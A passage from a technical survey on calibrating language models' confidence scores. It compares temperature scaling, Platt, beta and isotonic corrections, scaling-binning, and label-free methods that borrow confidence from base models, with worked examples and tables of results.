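where $\sigma$ turns log-odds back into a probability. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* applies this to agents that carry out long software tasks. The paper's own method builds an agent's overall confidence from separate confidences in parts of the work. It remained the best calibrated after every method had received its own fitted temperature, so rescaling did not make up for a poorer estimate.

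A temperature may not make a model's stated confidence useful if the model is about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards scores only the correctness of an answer, not the stated confidence, and that the trained models are often overconfident. Suppose such a model states a confidence of either 80% or 99% and is right about half of the time in both cases. A temperature of 48 changes those numbers to 51% and 52%. They then roughly match the model's accuracy, but they give a user almost no help in deciding which answers to check.

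## Fitting a correction curve to any confidence score

Dividing log-odds by a temperature is one way to make a model's reported confidence more reliable. Many other curves can do this without the logits. They need only a score that tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, such as a token probability, a percentage stated in the model's reply, or the share of repeated answers that agree. The user collects answers with scores $s_i$, marks each one right ($z_i = 1$) or wrong ($z_i = 0$), and fits a function $g$ so that $g(s)$ is close to the proportion of right answers among those with score $s$. A new answer with score $s$ then gets the confidence $g(s)$.

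This approach relies on the order of the scores and uses the labels to set their scale. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about medical images, justifies the approach on the ground that the order of badly calibrated confidences may still be informative.

A curve of this kind uses less information than a temperature applied to all the options. Suppose a model gives 90% to its answer on two four-option questions. On the first, one other option has the remaining 10%, and on the second, the other three share it equally. A temperature of 2.5 lowers the confidence to 71% on the first and 55% on the second, but a curve has to give both answers the same corrected confidence. The difference can be large. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) describes a group of decisions for which the model's median confidence was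 0.999. After a temperature was applied, the middle 80% of the confidences ranged from 0.41 to 0.93.

### Smooth curves with two or three parameters

Platt scaling dates from 1999, when John Platt proposed it for support vector machines, a type of classifier whose scores are distances, not probabilities. It fits a logistic curve. For a score that already lies between 0 and 1, the usual form is

$$g(s) = \sigma\!\left(a \ln \frac{s}{1-s} + b\right)$$

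where $\sigma$ turns log-odds back into a probability. The user chooses $a$ and $b$ to minimise the negative log-likelihood of the labels. With $b = 0$, this is temperature scaling with $T = 1/a$.

The shift $b$ matters most when a model is usually wrong, because it can move a stated confidence from above 50% to below 50%, which temperature scaling cannot do. With $a = 0.5$ and $b = -1.5$, Platt scaling turns 90% into 40% and 60% into 21%.

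Some software applies the logistic curve to the probability itself, as $\sigma(as + b)$. *Random Forest Calibration* (2025) notes that this version cannot leave scores unchanged, even if they are already calibrated. In *CalArena*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) compared dozens of correction methods in nearly 2,000 experiments on tabular data and images, but did not test language models. Applying the curve to probabilities made predictions worse in their largest set of two-class experiments, while applying it to log-odds was among the three best methods overall.

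Beta calibration, also among the best three, adds a third parameter:

$$g(s) = \sigma\big(a \ln s - b \ln(1-s) + c\big)$$

The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) attributes the difference between the two curves to their assumptions about how scores are distributed. Platt's curve follows from assuming that the scores in each class are normally distributed with the same variance. Beta calibration assumes beta distributions, which describe quantities between 0 and 1. Setting $a = b$ in beta calibration gives Platt scaling, and setting $a = b = 1$ with $c = 0$ leaves every score unchanged.

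Separate values of $a$ and $b$ let the beta curve correct the two ends of the scale differently. With $a = 1$, $b = 0.25$ and $c = 0$, it lowers a confidence of 99% to 76% but one of 10% only to 9%. It lowers 50% to 37%, whereas a Platt curve through the same two points would lower it to 24%.

Both methods fit badly when the true relation between score and accuracy differs in shape from the curve they fit. Suppose a model gives equal numbers of answers at confidences of 50%, 80% and 94%, and is right 50%, 50% and 95% of the time. Accuracy is flat and then jumps, which a logistic curve cannot reproduce. The best Platt fit gives corrected confidences of 41%, 68% and 86%, and more labels will not improve it.

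### Histogram binning and isotonic regression

Histogram binning makes no assumption about the shape of the correction curve. It divides the scores into bins and replaces every score in a bin with the proportion of answers in that bin that were right. The bins can have equal width or hold equal numbers of answers. Equal widths work poorly if most scores are close to 1, because a few bins then hold nearly all the answers and the others have too few to give a reliable proportion.

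Isotonic regression lets the data set the bins. It looks for the function $m$ that minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(z_i - m(s_i)\big)^2$$

among all functions that never decrease as the score rises. The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm finds it. The algorithm sorts the answers by score and starts with each one as its own block, whose value is 1 or 0. Whenever a block has a lower value than the block before it, the algorithm merges the two and gives the merged block their average. It then checks the merged block against its predecessor in the same way.

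Take eight answers with these outcomes:

| Confidence | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| After the first four answers | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Final value | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 |

The answer at 0.70 is right and the one at 0.75 is wrong, so the algorithm pools them at 0.50. The wrong answer at 0.80 has a value of 0, which is below 0.50, so it joins the block and lowers the average to 0.33. The next violation is the wrong answer at 0.95. Pooling it with the right answer at 0.90 gives 0.50, which is below the value of 1 at 0.85, so the answer at 0.85 joins the block and raises the average to 0.67.

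On these eight answers the Brier score falls from 0.32 to 0.17, but the example also shows how isotonic regression overfits. The values at the two ends each come from one answer. Because a single answer at 0.99 happened to be right, every future answer with that score will get a confidence of 100%.

*Beyond ECE* (2026) found this danger in practice with XGBoost, a classifier built from decision trees. The uncorrected confidences were unsafe on 6 of 15 datasets by the paper's measure of risk. Isotonic regression raised the number to 11, and Platt scaling lowered it to 3.

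The steps also erase distinctions, since answers scored 0.70 and 0.80 now get the same confidence. Centred isotonic regression avoids this by placing each block's value at the block's average score and drawing straight lines between these points. In the example, the value 0.33 goes at a score of 0.75 and 0.67 goes at 0.90, so an answer scored 0.80 gets a confidence of 0.44. Berta and colleagues found that this smoother version outperformed the standard one.

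They also explain why papers can disagree about binning. Methods that output bin averages do well on ECE, which also compares bin averages, but in their experiments these methods often gave a worse Brier score than no correction. A correction that depends only on the model's output cannot improve how well that output separates the classes, so any fall in the Brier score must come from better calibration. They therefore rank methods by the change in the Brier score.

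### The number of labels each method needs

The fewer labels a bin has, the less reliable its observed accuracy is. If the true accuracy is 70%, the observed figure will typically be off by 14 percentage points with ten labels and by 5 points with a hundred. Getting ten bins to that 5-point error requires a thousand labels, whereas a smooth curve uses every label to fit the same two or three parameters.

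Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) report in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* that a smooth curve needs a number of labels proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$ to reach a calibration error of $\epsilon$, provided that some curve in its family achieves that error. Histogram binning with $B$ bins needs a number proportional to $B/\epsilon^2$.

Smooth curves can still overfit small calibration sets. If every right answer in the set scores higher than every wrong one, the best value of $a$ in Platt scaling is infinite, and the curve becomes a jump from 0 to 1. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* guards against extreme fits with a penalty that pulls $a$ towards 1 and $b$ towards 0, the values that leave the score uncorrected. It requires at least ten answers per bin for histogram binning. It notes that isotonic regression has no such safeguard.

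The choice of correction curve matters less when there are plenty of labels. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) found that replacing Platt scaling with histogram binning or isotonic regression changed the ECE by only 0.01 to 0.03, which it attributes to its larger training sets. Temperature scaling was generally ineffective on the same task.

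### Scaling-binning and the error that remains

Nobody can fully measure the error that a smooth curve leaves, however many labels they have. The curve can output any value between 0 and 1, so few test answers share the same confidence. Users have to group answers with similar confidence into bins, where errors in opposite directions can cancel. Kumar and colleagues prove that for any choice of bins there is a case in which the measured error is zero but the true error, a root-mean-square gap between confidence and accuracy, is at least 0.49. On ImageNet, a large image dataset, the measured error of a Platt-scaled classifier was about 0.02 with 15 bins. Finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice as high.

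Their remedy, scaling-binning, has three steps:

1. Fit a smooth curve $g$, such as Platt's, to labelled answers.
2. Apply $g$ to further answers and divide the results into $B$ bins with equal numbers of answers.
3. Replace each value of $g$ with the average of $g$ in its bin, computed on a third group of answers.

Histogram binning averages the right-or-wrong labels in each bin, while scaling-binning averages the values of the curve, which vary far less. In a bin where $g$ runs from 0.76 to 0.84, an average of ten values can be off by only a few points, while an average of ten labels would typically miss a true accuracy of 80% by 13 points. Scaling-binning uses labels only in its first step, when it fits the curve. The number of examples it needs grows as $1/\epsilon^2 + B$, where $\epsilon$ is the calibration error and $B$ is the number of bins. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors,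 an error of 0.05 with ten bins requires 410 examples, compared with 4,000 for histogram binning. When Kumar and colleagues corrected an image classifier with 1,000 examples and 100 bins per class, scaling-binning had a 35% lower calibration error than histogram binning.

The output now takes only $B$ different values, so many test answers share each one, and a user can compare that value directly with their accuracy. The plain squared gap overstates the error, because chance alone makes the observed accuracy differ from the true one. Kumar and colleagues therefore use an estimator from meteorology that subtracts the expected effect of chance. For a value $s$ shared by $n_s$ test answers with observed accuracy $\hat{y}_s$, the squared error is approximately

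$$(s - \hat{y}_s)^2 - \frac{\hat{y}_s(1-\hat{y}_s)}{n_s - 1}$$

If 74 of 100 answers with a confidence of 0.80 are right, the squared gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.0036. Subtracting the correction of 0.0019 leaves 0.0017, which corresponds to an error of about 4 percentage points instead of 6. The estimate for the whole model is the average corrected squared gap over all confidence values, weighted by how often each value occurs.

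If no Platt curve fits well, the binned version may keep much of the error, because the method's guarantee is relative to the best curve in the chosen family. The user can at least detect the remaining error on a test set.

### Stated confidences and answer frequencies

Stated confidence is the natural score to test these methods on, because a user can get it from any model that returns text. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) fitted four corrections to half of the stated confidences from two models with about three billion parameters each, then tested the corrections on the other half. The table shows the ECE. Questions in PopQA and NQOpen have short factual answers.

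| Model and test | Uncorrected | Temperature | Platt | Isotonic | Histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, PopQA | 0.568 | 0.302 | 0.008 | 0.075 | 0.147 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, NQOpen | 0.507 | 0.245 | 0.036 | 0.057 | 0.191 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, NQOpen | 0.555 | 0.304 | 0.016 | 0.054 | 0.033 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 0.176 | 0.021 | 0.026 | 0.078 | 0.232 |

Platt scaling is best on all three factual tests, where a temperature leaves a large error. The 50% floor would explain that error. If a temperature pushed every confidence down to 50% and the models were right on 20 to 26% of the questions, the remaining errors would be exactly this size. On MMLU, where the uncorrected error is much smaller, a temperature does as well as Platt scaling. Histogram binning makes the MMLU error worse, perhaps because some bins held few answers.

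Isotonic regression also works well on stated confidence. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) applied it to three models on seven datasets. The paper measured confidence against a model's ability to answer a question rather than the correctness of one particular answer. The ECE fell in 19 of the 21 model-dataset combinations, and in the other two it was already below 0.015.

A correction curve has less information to use when a model repeats the same few high numbers. A low ECE after correction can hide this, as with the earlier model whose 80% and 99% became 51% and 52%. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), which studies models trained to interpret another model's internal states, gives an example in which the calibration came from the labels used to fit the curves. On a random split of the data, temperature, Platt, beta and isotonic calibration all brought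 the ECE of almost every score close to zero, including the least informative ones.

Higher stated confidence usually goes with higher accuracy. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) fitted Platt curves to 22 combinations of model and task, and the slope $a$ was positive in every one.

Answer frequencies offer a finer scale. In *Uncertainty Distillation*, Hager, Mueller and colleagues (2025) sampled Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct 100 times on each of 20,000 calibration questions. They removed differences in punctuation and capitalisation, counted how often each distinct answer occurred, and used isotonic regression to map that frequency to the probability of being correct. If a model answers B 60 times, A 30 times and C 10 times, and B is right, the question contributes a right answer at a frequency of 0.60 and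 wrong ones at 0.30 and 0.10. The frequency can take a hundred different values, but fitting the curve requires two million generated answers per dataset.

### Comparisons on token probabilities

In *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026) compared temperature, Platt, beta and isotonic calibration on a much larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The confidence score was the probability of the chosen letter for the multiple-choice questions of MMLU and TruthfulQA, and the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities for AmbigQA, a set of open questions that often have more than one reading. On MMLU, they fitted the curves on the validation questions and tested them on the test questions. TruthfulQA has no such division, so they split its 684 usable questions into ten parts and tested each part with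 curves fitted on the other nine, or about 615 labels.

All four methods substantially reduced the calibration error, and Nikas and colleagues do not identify a best one. Using a curve with fine-tuning often gave better results than the curve alone on a measure that combines calibration with usefulness for decisions, although the gains were not always additive.

In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) tested five smaller instruction-tuned and reasoning models on three sets of mathematics problems. When the confidence score was the average probability of the final answer's tokens, isotonic regression gave a lower ECE than temperature scaling in all 15 combinations of model and problem set. On GSMHard, a harder version of GSM8K, isotonic regression reduced the ECE of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 0.622 to 0.064, while temperature scaling reduced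 it to 0.091.

They also asked each model whether its own answer was true and used the probability of "True" relative to "False" as the score. This time they fitted a full Platt curve, including the shift, and the two methods did about equally well. Platt scaling had the lower error in eight combinations and isotonic regression in six, with one tie. The shift may explain much of the difference from the earlier result, though the confidence scores also differ. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the problem set SVAMP, the fitted slope was −0.30, meaning that higher confidence went with slightly lower accuracy. The Platt curve therefore reversed the order of the scores, which isotonic regression cannot do because its curve never falls.

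Fifty labelled examples were enough for a large improvement with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the hardest test needed the fewest examples. Ma and colleagues explain this by the number of errors in the sample. The model gets 82% of GSM8K right, so fifty random answers include about nine wrong ones, while on GSMHard, where it gets 35% right, they include about 33. Confident mistakes reveal overconfidence, and an accurate model makes few of them. Ma and colleagues suggest choosing a calibration set with more errors. Unless the examples are then weighted back to their true proportions when fitting the curve, the corrected confidence will be too low.

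## Taking confidence from the base model

Researchers fit most temperatures and correction curves to answers labeled right or wrong. In medicine or mathematics, labeling takes expert time, while unlabeled questions are plentiful wherever a model is in use. The second view of where the lost information lies is that the base model is still well calibrated on the same questions. If so, its probabilities can replace the labels. Researchers have used those probabilities to set a temperature for the tuned model and to score the tuned model's answers one by one.

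### Matching the base model's probabilities

The most direct method needs only a set of questions. The user runs both models on each question $x_i$ and computes their probabilities for the options. The user then chooses the temperature that brings the tuned model's probabilities $q$ closest to the base model's probabilities $p$ in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$T^* = \arg\min_{T>0} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{k} p_k(x_i) \log \frac{p_k(x_i)}{q_k(T \mid x_i)}$$

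Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, call this method naive confidence alignment. They found that it overcorrects, leaving tuned models underconfident. They trace the problem to disagreement examples, which are questions where the two models choose different answers.

Consider 200 questions with two options each:

| Questions | Number | Base model's probability for the tuned model's answer | Right answers by the tuned model |
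|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, same answer | 100 | 0.90 | 90 |
| Hard, same answer | 50 | 0.60 | 37 |
| Hard, different answers | 50 | 0.40 | 27 |

The base model is perfectly calibrated here. It has 90% confidence on the easy questions and gets 90 of 100 right. On the hard ones it has 60% confidence and gets 60 of 100 right, made up of the 37 in the second row and the 23 disagreements that the tuned model gets wrong. The tuned model always favours its answer by 4 logits, so its uncorrected confidence is 98%, but it gets only 154 of the 200 questions right, or 77%.

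Because the tuned model's margin never varies, any temperature gives all its answers the same confidence. The divergence is lowest when that confidence equals the average probability the base model gives those answers across the 200 questions, which is 0.70. The fitted temperature is 4.7, and the corrected model is underconfident by 7 points because of the 50 questions on which the two models disagree. The base model gives the tuned model's answer 40% on those questions, but with two options, no temperature can lower the tuned model's confidence in its answer below 50%. A temperature fitted to the disagreements alone would rise without limit. Luo, Wang and colleagues found that training on disagreement examples alone gradually pushed the temperature to a very high value for Yi-1.5-9B-Chat on two MMLU subjects.

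A smaller error would remain even if the tuned model took over the base model's confidence exactly, because that confidence describes how often the base model is right. In the example that is 75%, 2 points below the tuned model's accuracy. The difference comes entirely from the quarter of questions on which the two models disagree, where the tuned model is 8 points more accurate. Luo, Wang and colleagues expect such a gap because tuning usually improves accuracy. It may often be small, since Hu and colleagues found that accuracy on MMLU-Pro changed by three points at most.

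### Fitting only where the two models agree

The remedy of Luo, Wang and colleagues, Disagreement-Aware Confidence Alignment (DACA), drops the disagreement examples from the fit. With $\hat{y}_{\text{base}}$ and $\hat{y}_{\text{tuned}}$ as the two models' answers, the loss for one question is

$$\ell(T; x) = \mathbf{1}\{\hat{y}_{\text{base}} = \hat{y}_{\text{tuned}}\} \sum_{k} p_k(x) \log \frac{p_k(x)}{q_k(T \mid x)}$$

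where the first factor is 1 if the answers match and 0 otherwise. In the example, the average base probability over the remaining 150 questions is 0.80, which gives a temperature of 2.9. The corrected confidence is 3 points too high instead of 7 points too low. The user applies this temperature to every later question, including those on which the models would disagree, and no longer needs the base model.

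The table compares DACA with a single temperature fitted to labels, using ECE. MedMCQA contains questions from medical entrance examinations, and MathQA contains mathematical word problems. All the tuned models are released instruct or chat versions.

| Model and test | Uncorrected | DACA, no labels | Labelled temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, MMLU | 0.237 | 0.086 | 0.097 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 0.164 | 0.084 | 0.087 |
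| Llama-3-70B, MMLU | 0.129 | 0.078 | 0.084 |
| Yi-1.5-34B, MMLU | 0.162 | 0.095 | 0.086 |
| Llama-3-70B, MedMCQA | 0.198 | 0.035 | 0.036 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MedMCQA | 0.218 | 0.039 | 0.041 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, MathQA | 0.222 | 0.037 | 0.042 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MathQA | 0.152 | 0.075 | 0.030 |

DACA does about as well as the labelled method in most rows, though not for the model that specialises in mathematics. Its small lead on MMLU deserves little weight. Luo, Wang and colleagues fitted a separate temperature for each of the 57 subjects, so the labelled method had only each subject's small validation set to learn from. They also computed ECE within each subject and averaged the results. A subject has about 250 test questions on average, and with so few spread over ten bins, chance alone would give a perfectly calibrated model an ECE of roughly 0.05 to 0.07.

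The Allen Institute for AI has released versions of Llama-3.1-8B after SFT, after DPO, and after a final stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, so calibration can be compared across the stages of tuning. On MedMCQA, their calibration errors are 0.149, 0.251 and 0.252 before correction, and 0.046, 0.054 and 0.060 with DACA. Preference tuning added about 0.10 to the error, and DACA removed nearly all of that increase.

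GPT-4o has no public base model, so Luo, Wang and colleagues used small base models from other families as references instead. Better-calibrated references gave better results. GPT-4o's ECE on MedMCQA fell from 0.212 to 0.070 with Gemma-3-12B, 0.078 with Qwen2.5-7B and 0.080 with Llama-3-8B.

This success is hard to reconcile with the theory behind the method, because a small model from another developer cannot contain information about the uncertainty that GPT-4o lost in tuning. It can only indicate roughly how hard the questions are, but setting a single temperature seems to require little more. DACA takes a general level of confidence from the base model, while the differences in confidence between answers still come from the tuned model's logits.

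For open questions, Luo, Wang and colleagues ask each model whether the tuned model's answer is correct and treat "Yes" and "No" as the two options. On TruthfulQA, the correction lowers the ECE of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct from 0.310 to 0.052. But its corrected Brier score is 0.252, slightly worse than the 0.250 it would get with a confidence of 50% in every answer, so the low ECE is weak evidence that the corrected confidences are useful. For Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the ECE is still 0.254 after correction.

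### Giving disagreements a partial weight

Discarding every disagreement wastes data, and in the 200-question example it also leaves the model slightly overconfident. In *SupportCal* (September 2026), Luo, Lin and colleagues found that the typical tuned model disagreed with its base model on 29% of MedMCQA questions and 47% of MathQA questions. As they added more of the disagreements back into the fit, the average error fell until about half were included, then rose.

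Their method, also called SupportCal, keeps agreement examples at full weight and gives each disagreement example a weight between 0 and 1. The first part of the weight is relative support, the base model's probability for the tuned model's answer divided by its probability for its own:

$$u_n = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(\hat{y}_{\text{tuned}} \mid x_n)}{\max_k p_{\text{base}}(k \mid x_n)}$$

For the disagreements in the example, the relative support is 0.40 / 0.60 = 0.67. If the base model instead gave 95% to its own answer and 2% to the tuned model's, the relative support would be 0.02, so the question would hardly affect the fit.

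High relative support can mean that two answers are close rivals, or that the base model has spread its probability over all the options because it has no information about the question. To tell these cases apart, Luo, Lin and colleagues compute the same ratio for one, two or four other base models of similar size and take the average, $c_n$. They weight each disagreement example by $u_n c_n$ and choose the temperature that minimises the weighted average of the KL divergences. The other models affect only the weights, and the tuned model's own base model still supplies the probabilities to match.

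If the average support from other models were 0.36 in the example, each disagreement would have a weight of 0.24. The weighted average base probability would then be 0.77, equal to the tuned model's accuracy. The two will rarely match exactly in real data, but the example shows why giving disagreements partial weight can work better than including or excluding them all.

### When the best temperature is finite

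Luo, Lin and colleagues also derive the exact condition under which a fit of this kind has a finite best temperature. As before, let $\beta = 1/T$, so that an infinite temperature corresponds to $\beta = 0$. For one question with tuned logits $z_n$, the slope of the KL divergence is

$$\ell_n'(\beta) = \sum_k q_k(\beta)\, z_{n,k} - \sum_k p_k\, z_{n,k}$$

This is the average tuned logit under the tuned model's rescaled probabilities, minus the average under the base model's probabilities. The slope never falls as $\beta$ grows, because its own rate of change is the variance of the logits. The divergence therefore has a single lowest point, and the slope at $\beta = 0$ shows where it lies. There the rescaled probabilities are all equal, so the first average is the plain mean $\bar{z}_n$ of the logits. The condition depends on the margin

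$$m_n = \sum_k p_k\, z_{n,k} - \bar{z}_n$$

If the weighted average of these margins over all questions is positive, the divergence falls as $\beta$ rises from zero, and exactly one temperature is best, which is finite. If the average is zero or negative, the divergence only rises, and the fit drives the temperature towards infinity. The proof assumes that the base model gives every option some probability and that the tuned logits differ on at least one question.

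DACA's case against disagreement examples relies on a stronger statement. Proposition 3.3 of Luo, Wang and colleagues says that the best temperature for a question with $K$ options is infinite whenever the base model gives the tuned model's answer a probability below $1/K$. The margin shows that this is not always true. Take three options with tuned logits of 3, 2.9 and −10 and base probabilities of 0.30, 0.69 and 0.01. The tuned model chooses the first option, to which the base model gives less than one third, so the proposition predicts an infinite temperature. But the margin is

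$$0.30 \times 3 + 0.69 \times 2.9 - 0.01 \times 10 - \frac{3 + 2.9 - 10}{3} \approx 4.17$$

which is positive. The best temperature is about 3.45. It gives the options probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, for a divergence of 0.08. An infinite temperature would give each option a third, for a divergence of 0.44. The two models almost agree that the third option is wrong, and an infinite temperature would erase that agreement.

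The published proof has a gap because one step relies on the claim that equal probabilities are "typically" a better match than a distribution concentrated on the tuned model's answer. With two options, the proposition is correct because the margin is $(p - \tfrac{1}{2})$ times the difference between the logits, where $p$ is the base model's probability for the tuned model's answer. With more options, the proposition fails when the tuned model gives a second option almost as much probability as its answer, the base model gives that second option more probability than the answer, and both models give the remaining options almost none.

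Disagreements with a positive margin occur in practice, and SupportCal tends to give them more weight than disagreements with a negative margin. Their average weights were 0.37 and 0.24 respectively on MedMCQA, and 0.32 and 0.19 on MathQA. The weights do not guarantee a finite temperature, but they reduce the influence of the examples that push it upwards.

SupportCal had a lower average error than DACA on each of the three test sets. In the third, TweetEval Sentiment, a model classifies the sentiment of tweets.

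| Test and number of tuned models | DACA | SupportCal |
|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA, 12 | 0.067 | 0.051 |
| MathQA, 7 | 0.078 | 0.057 |
| TweetEval Sentiment, 6 | 0.166 | 0.151 |

The gains are uneven. On MathQA, Yi-1.5-9B's error fell from 0.198 to 0.113, which accounts for more than half of the average improvement, while three of the seven models improved by less than 0.005. Errors on tweets remain large under both methods. A method that averages over reordered options did better than SupportCal on a few of the models. The paper does not compare SupportCal with a temperature fitted on labelled data.

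Including the other base models can lower the error. For Qwen2.5-14B on MathQA, weights based on relative support alone gave an error of 0.084, worse than DACA's 0.061, and adding the other models lowered it to 0.061. However, these models are not an independent check, because SupportCal selects the combination of available models of similar size that gives the tuned model's answers the most support on disagreement examples.

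### Comparing the two models layer by layer

*Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* compares the base and tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B layer by layer on MMLU. A model's logits normally come from its last layer, but applying the output matrix to the hidden state of an earlier layer gives a rough picture of which answer option was ahead at that point. When the two versions gave the same answer, their option probabilities stayed close through most of the layers. When they gave different answers, the probabilities were nearly the same in the early layers and then diverged sharply at one intermediate layer.

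The paper's method, Dual-Align, uses this pattern to fit a temperature in four steps:

1. For each question, compute the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two models' option probabilities at every layer. This is a symmetric relative of KL divergence that lies between 0 and 1 when computed with base-2 logarithms.
2. Find the layer $l^*$ at which the divergence increases most from the layer before, and call the size of that increase $\Delta$.
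3. For each model, take the logit $v^l$ of its final answer at every layer from $l^*$ to the last layer $L$. Turn these logits into shares with a softmax over layers and compute the entropy $S$ of the shares.
4. Choose the temperature that minimises the average over all questions of

$$(1 - \Delta)\, D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q(T)) + \Delta\, \big(S_{\text{tuned}}(T) - S_{\text{base}}\big)^2$$

When the two models process a question similarly, $\Delta$ is small and the fit mainly matches final probabilities, as in naive alignment, but when they process it very differently, the fit mainly matches the entropies. Examples on which the models disagree therefore stay in the fit without forcing the tuned model towards an answer it did not choose. The method still produces a single temperature, so it adds computation only during fitting.

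Low entropy means that the answer's logit is much larger at one layer than at the others, as after a late surge. Logits of 2, 5 and 12 at three successive layers give an entropy close to zero, while logits of 10, 10 and 10 give the highest possible entropy, 1.10. The formula therefore does not support the paper's description of low entropy as a sign that the tuned model commits to an answer early and then holds a steady, rigid confidence.

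On MMLU, Dual-Align reduced the ECE of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 0.108 to 0.029, compared with 0.078 for DACA and 0.015 for a temperature fitted with labels. For Gemma-3-27B, Dual-Align reduced ECE from 0.238 to 0.052, the same as the temperature fitted with labels, while DACA reduced it to 0.168.

The size of Dual-Align's advantage over DACA is uncertain. On MedMCQA, the Dual-Align paper reports an error of 0.269 for Gemma-3-27B after DACA and 0.129 after Dual-Align, but Luo, Lin and colleagues report 0.039 after DACA for the same model and test set. The Dual-Align paper also gives inconsistent errors for the same configuration of Llama-3.1-8B, 0.029 in one table and 0.024 in another. Always starting three quarters of the way through the layers gave 0.028, so searching for the layer of sharpest divergence may add little.

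### Scoring free-form answers with the base model

DACA and its successors require both models to choose from the same options. In free text, two models rarely write exactly the same words, so a rule based on matching answers would leave few examples. In BaseCal, the method of Tan and colleagues, the tuned model writes the answer and the base model only scores it.

The first version, BaseCal-ReEval, feeds the question and the tuned model's answer into the base model. It again takes the mean token probability as the confidence, but uses the base model's probabilities instead of the tuned model's.

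Suppose the tuned model answers "Canberra" in two tokens, "Can" and "berra", with probabilities of 0.97 and 0.99, so its confidence is 0.98. If the base model gives the same tokens 0.45 and 0.99, the new confidence is 0.72. Unlike DACA, this method takes a separate confidence from the base model for every answer, so it can change how the answers rank by confidence, as well as the scale of the confidences. It requires no fitting, but it needs a second large model in memory and a pass through that model for each answer.

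The second version, BaseCal-Proj, avoids most of that cost by imitating the base model. Tan and colleagues ran both models on the same questions and the tuned model's answers, and collected each model's last hidden state $h$ at each of an answer's $T$ tokens. They then trained a linear map to turn the tuned model's states into the base model's:

$$\min_{W,\,b} \; \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big\| W h_t^{\text{tuned}} + b - h_t^{\text{base}} \big\|^2$$

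To score a new answer, the user passes the mapped states through the base model's output layer and averages the resulting token probabilities. The rest of the base model is needed only during training, for which Tan and colleagues typically used 10,000 unlabeled questions. The tuned model still generates text from its original states, so its answers do not change.

The map must reproduce the length of the hidden state as well as its direction. The logits are a linear function of the state, so doubling its length has the same effect as halving the temperature. When Tan and colleagues trained the map to match only the direction, the ECE on TriviaQA was between 0.50 and 0.61 for all three models they tested, which is worse than with no correction.

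In the main tests, each prompt contained five examples and an instruction to answer briefly. A second language model judged whether each answer was correct, and its judgement differed from human judgement on 1 of 100 checked answers. The table gives the ECE, with results from a temperature fitted on labelled data for comparison.

| Model and test | Uncorrected | BaseCal-Proj | BaseCal-ReEval | Labelled temperature |
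|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 0.173 | 0.039 | 0.031 | 0.023 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Natural Questions | 0.453 | 0.249 | 0.246 | 0.046 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SQuAD | 0.526 | 0.313 | 0.296 | 0.091 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 0.341 | 0.139 | 0.112 | 0.090 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Natural Questions | 0.556 | 0.338 | 0.316 | 0.130 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SQuAD | 0.601 | 0.409 | 0.322 | 0.097 |
| Olmo2-7B, TriviaQA | 0.212 | 0.031 | 0.027 | 0.029 |
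| Olmo2-7B, Natural Questions | 0.440 | 0.271 | 0.230 | 0.074 |
| Olmo2-7B, SQuAD | 0.446 | 0.239 | 0.213 | 0.059 |

On TriviaQA, BaseCal does almost as well as a temperature fitted on labelled data, though it uses no labels. On Natural Questions and SQuAD, it removes only about a third to a half of the error, and the fitted temperature does far better. Nearly all the other label-free methods that Tan and colleagues tried did worse than BaseCal, including asking the model for its confidence and comparing repeated answers.

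Tan and colleagues do not explain the contrast between the test sets. Averaging token probabilities may be partly responsible. In the "Canberra" example, the base model gives the whole answer a probability of 0.45, but the easy second token raises the average to 0.72. The base model may therefore be better calibrated than this score suggests. Nakkiran and colleagues found base models well calibrated on short answers, but they measured how often sampled answers agreed in meaning rather than averaging token probabilities. The SQuAD test has a separate problem, because its questions refer to passages that were not in the prompt.

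BaseCal-ReEval and DACA can be compared directly on the multiple-choice questions of MMLU, where BaseCal-ReEval had the lower error for all three models. For Qwen2.5-7B, the error was 0.039 with BaseCal-ReEval and 0.070 with DACA. A temperature fitted on labelled data had an error of 0.226 on the same test. DACA also fits a single temperature, so a good labelled fit should have come close to DACA's error. The labelled method was probably not at its best there, so BaseCal's lead over it on MMLU is weak evidence that BaseCal is better.

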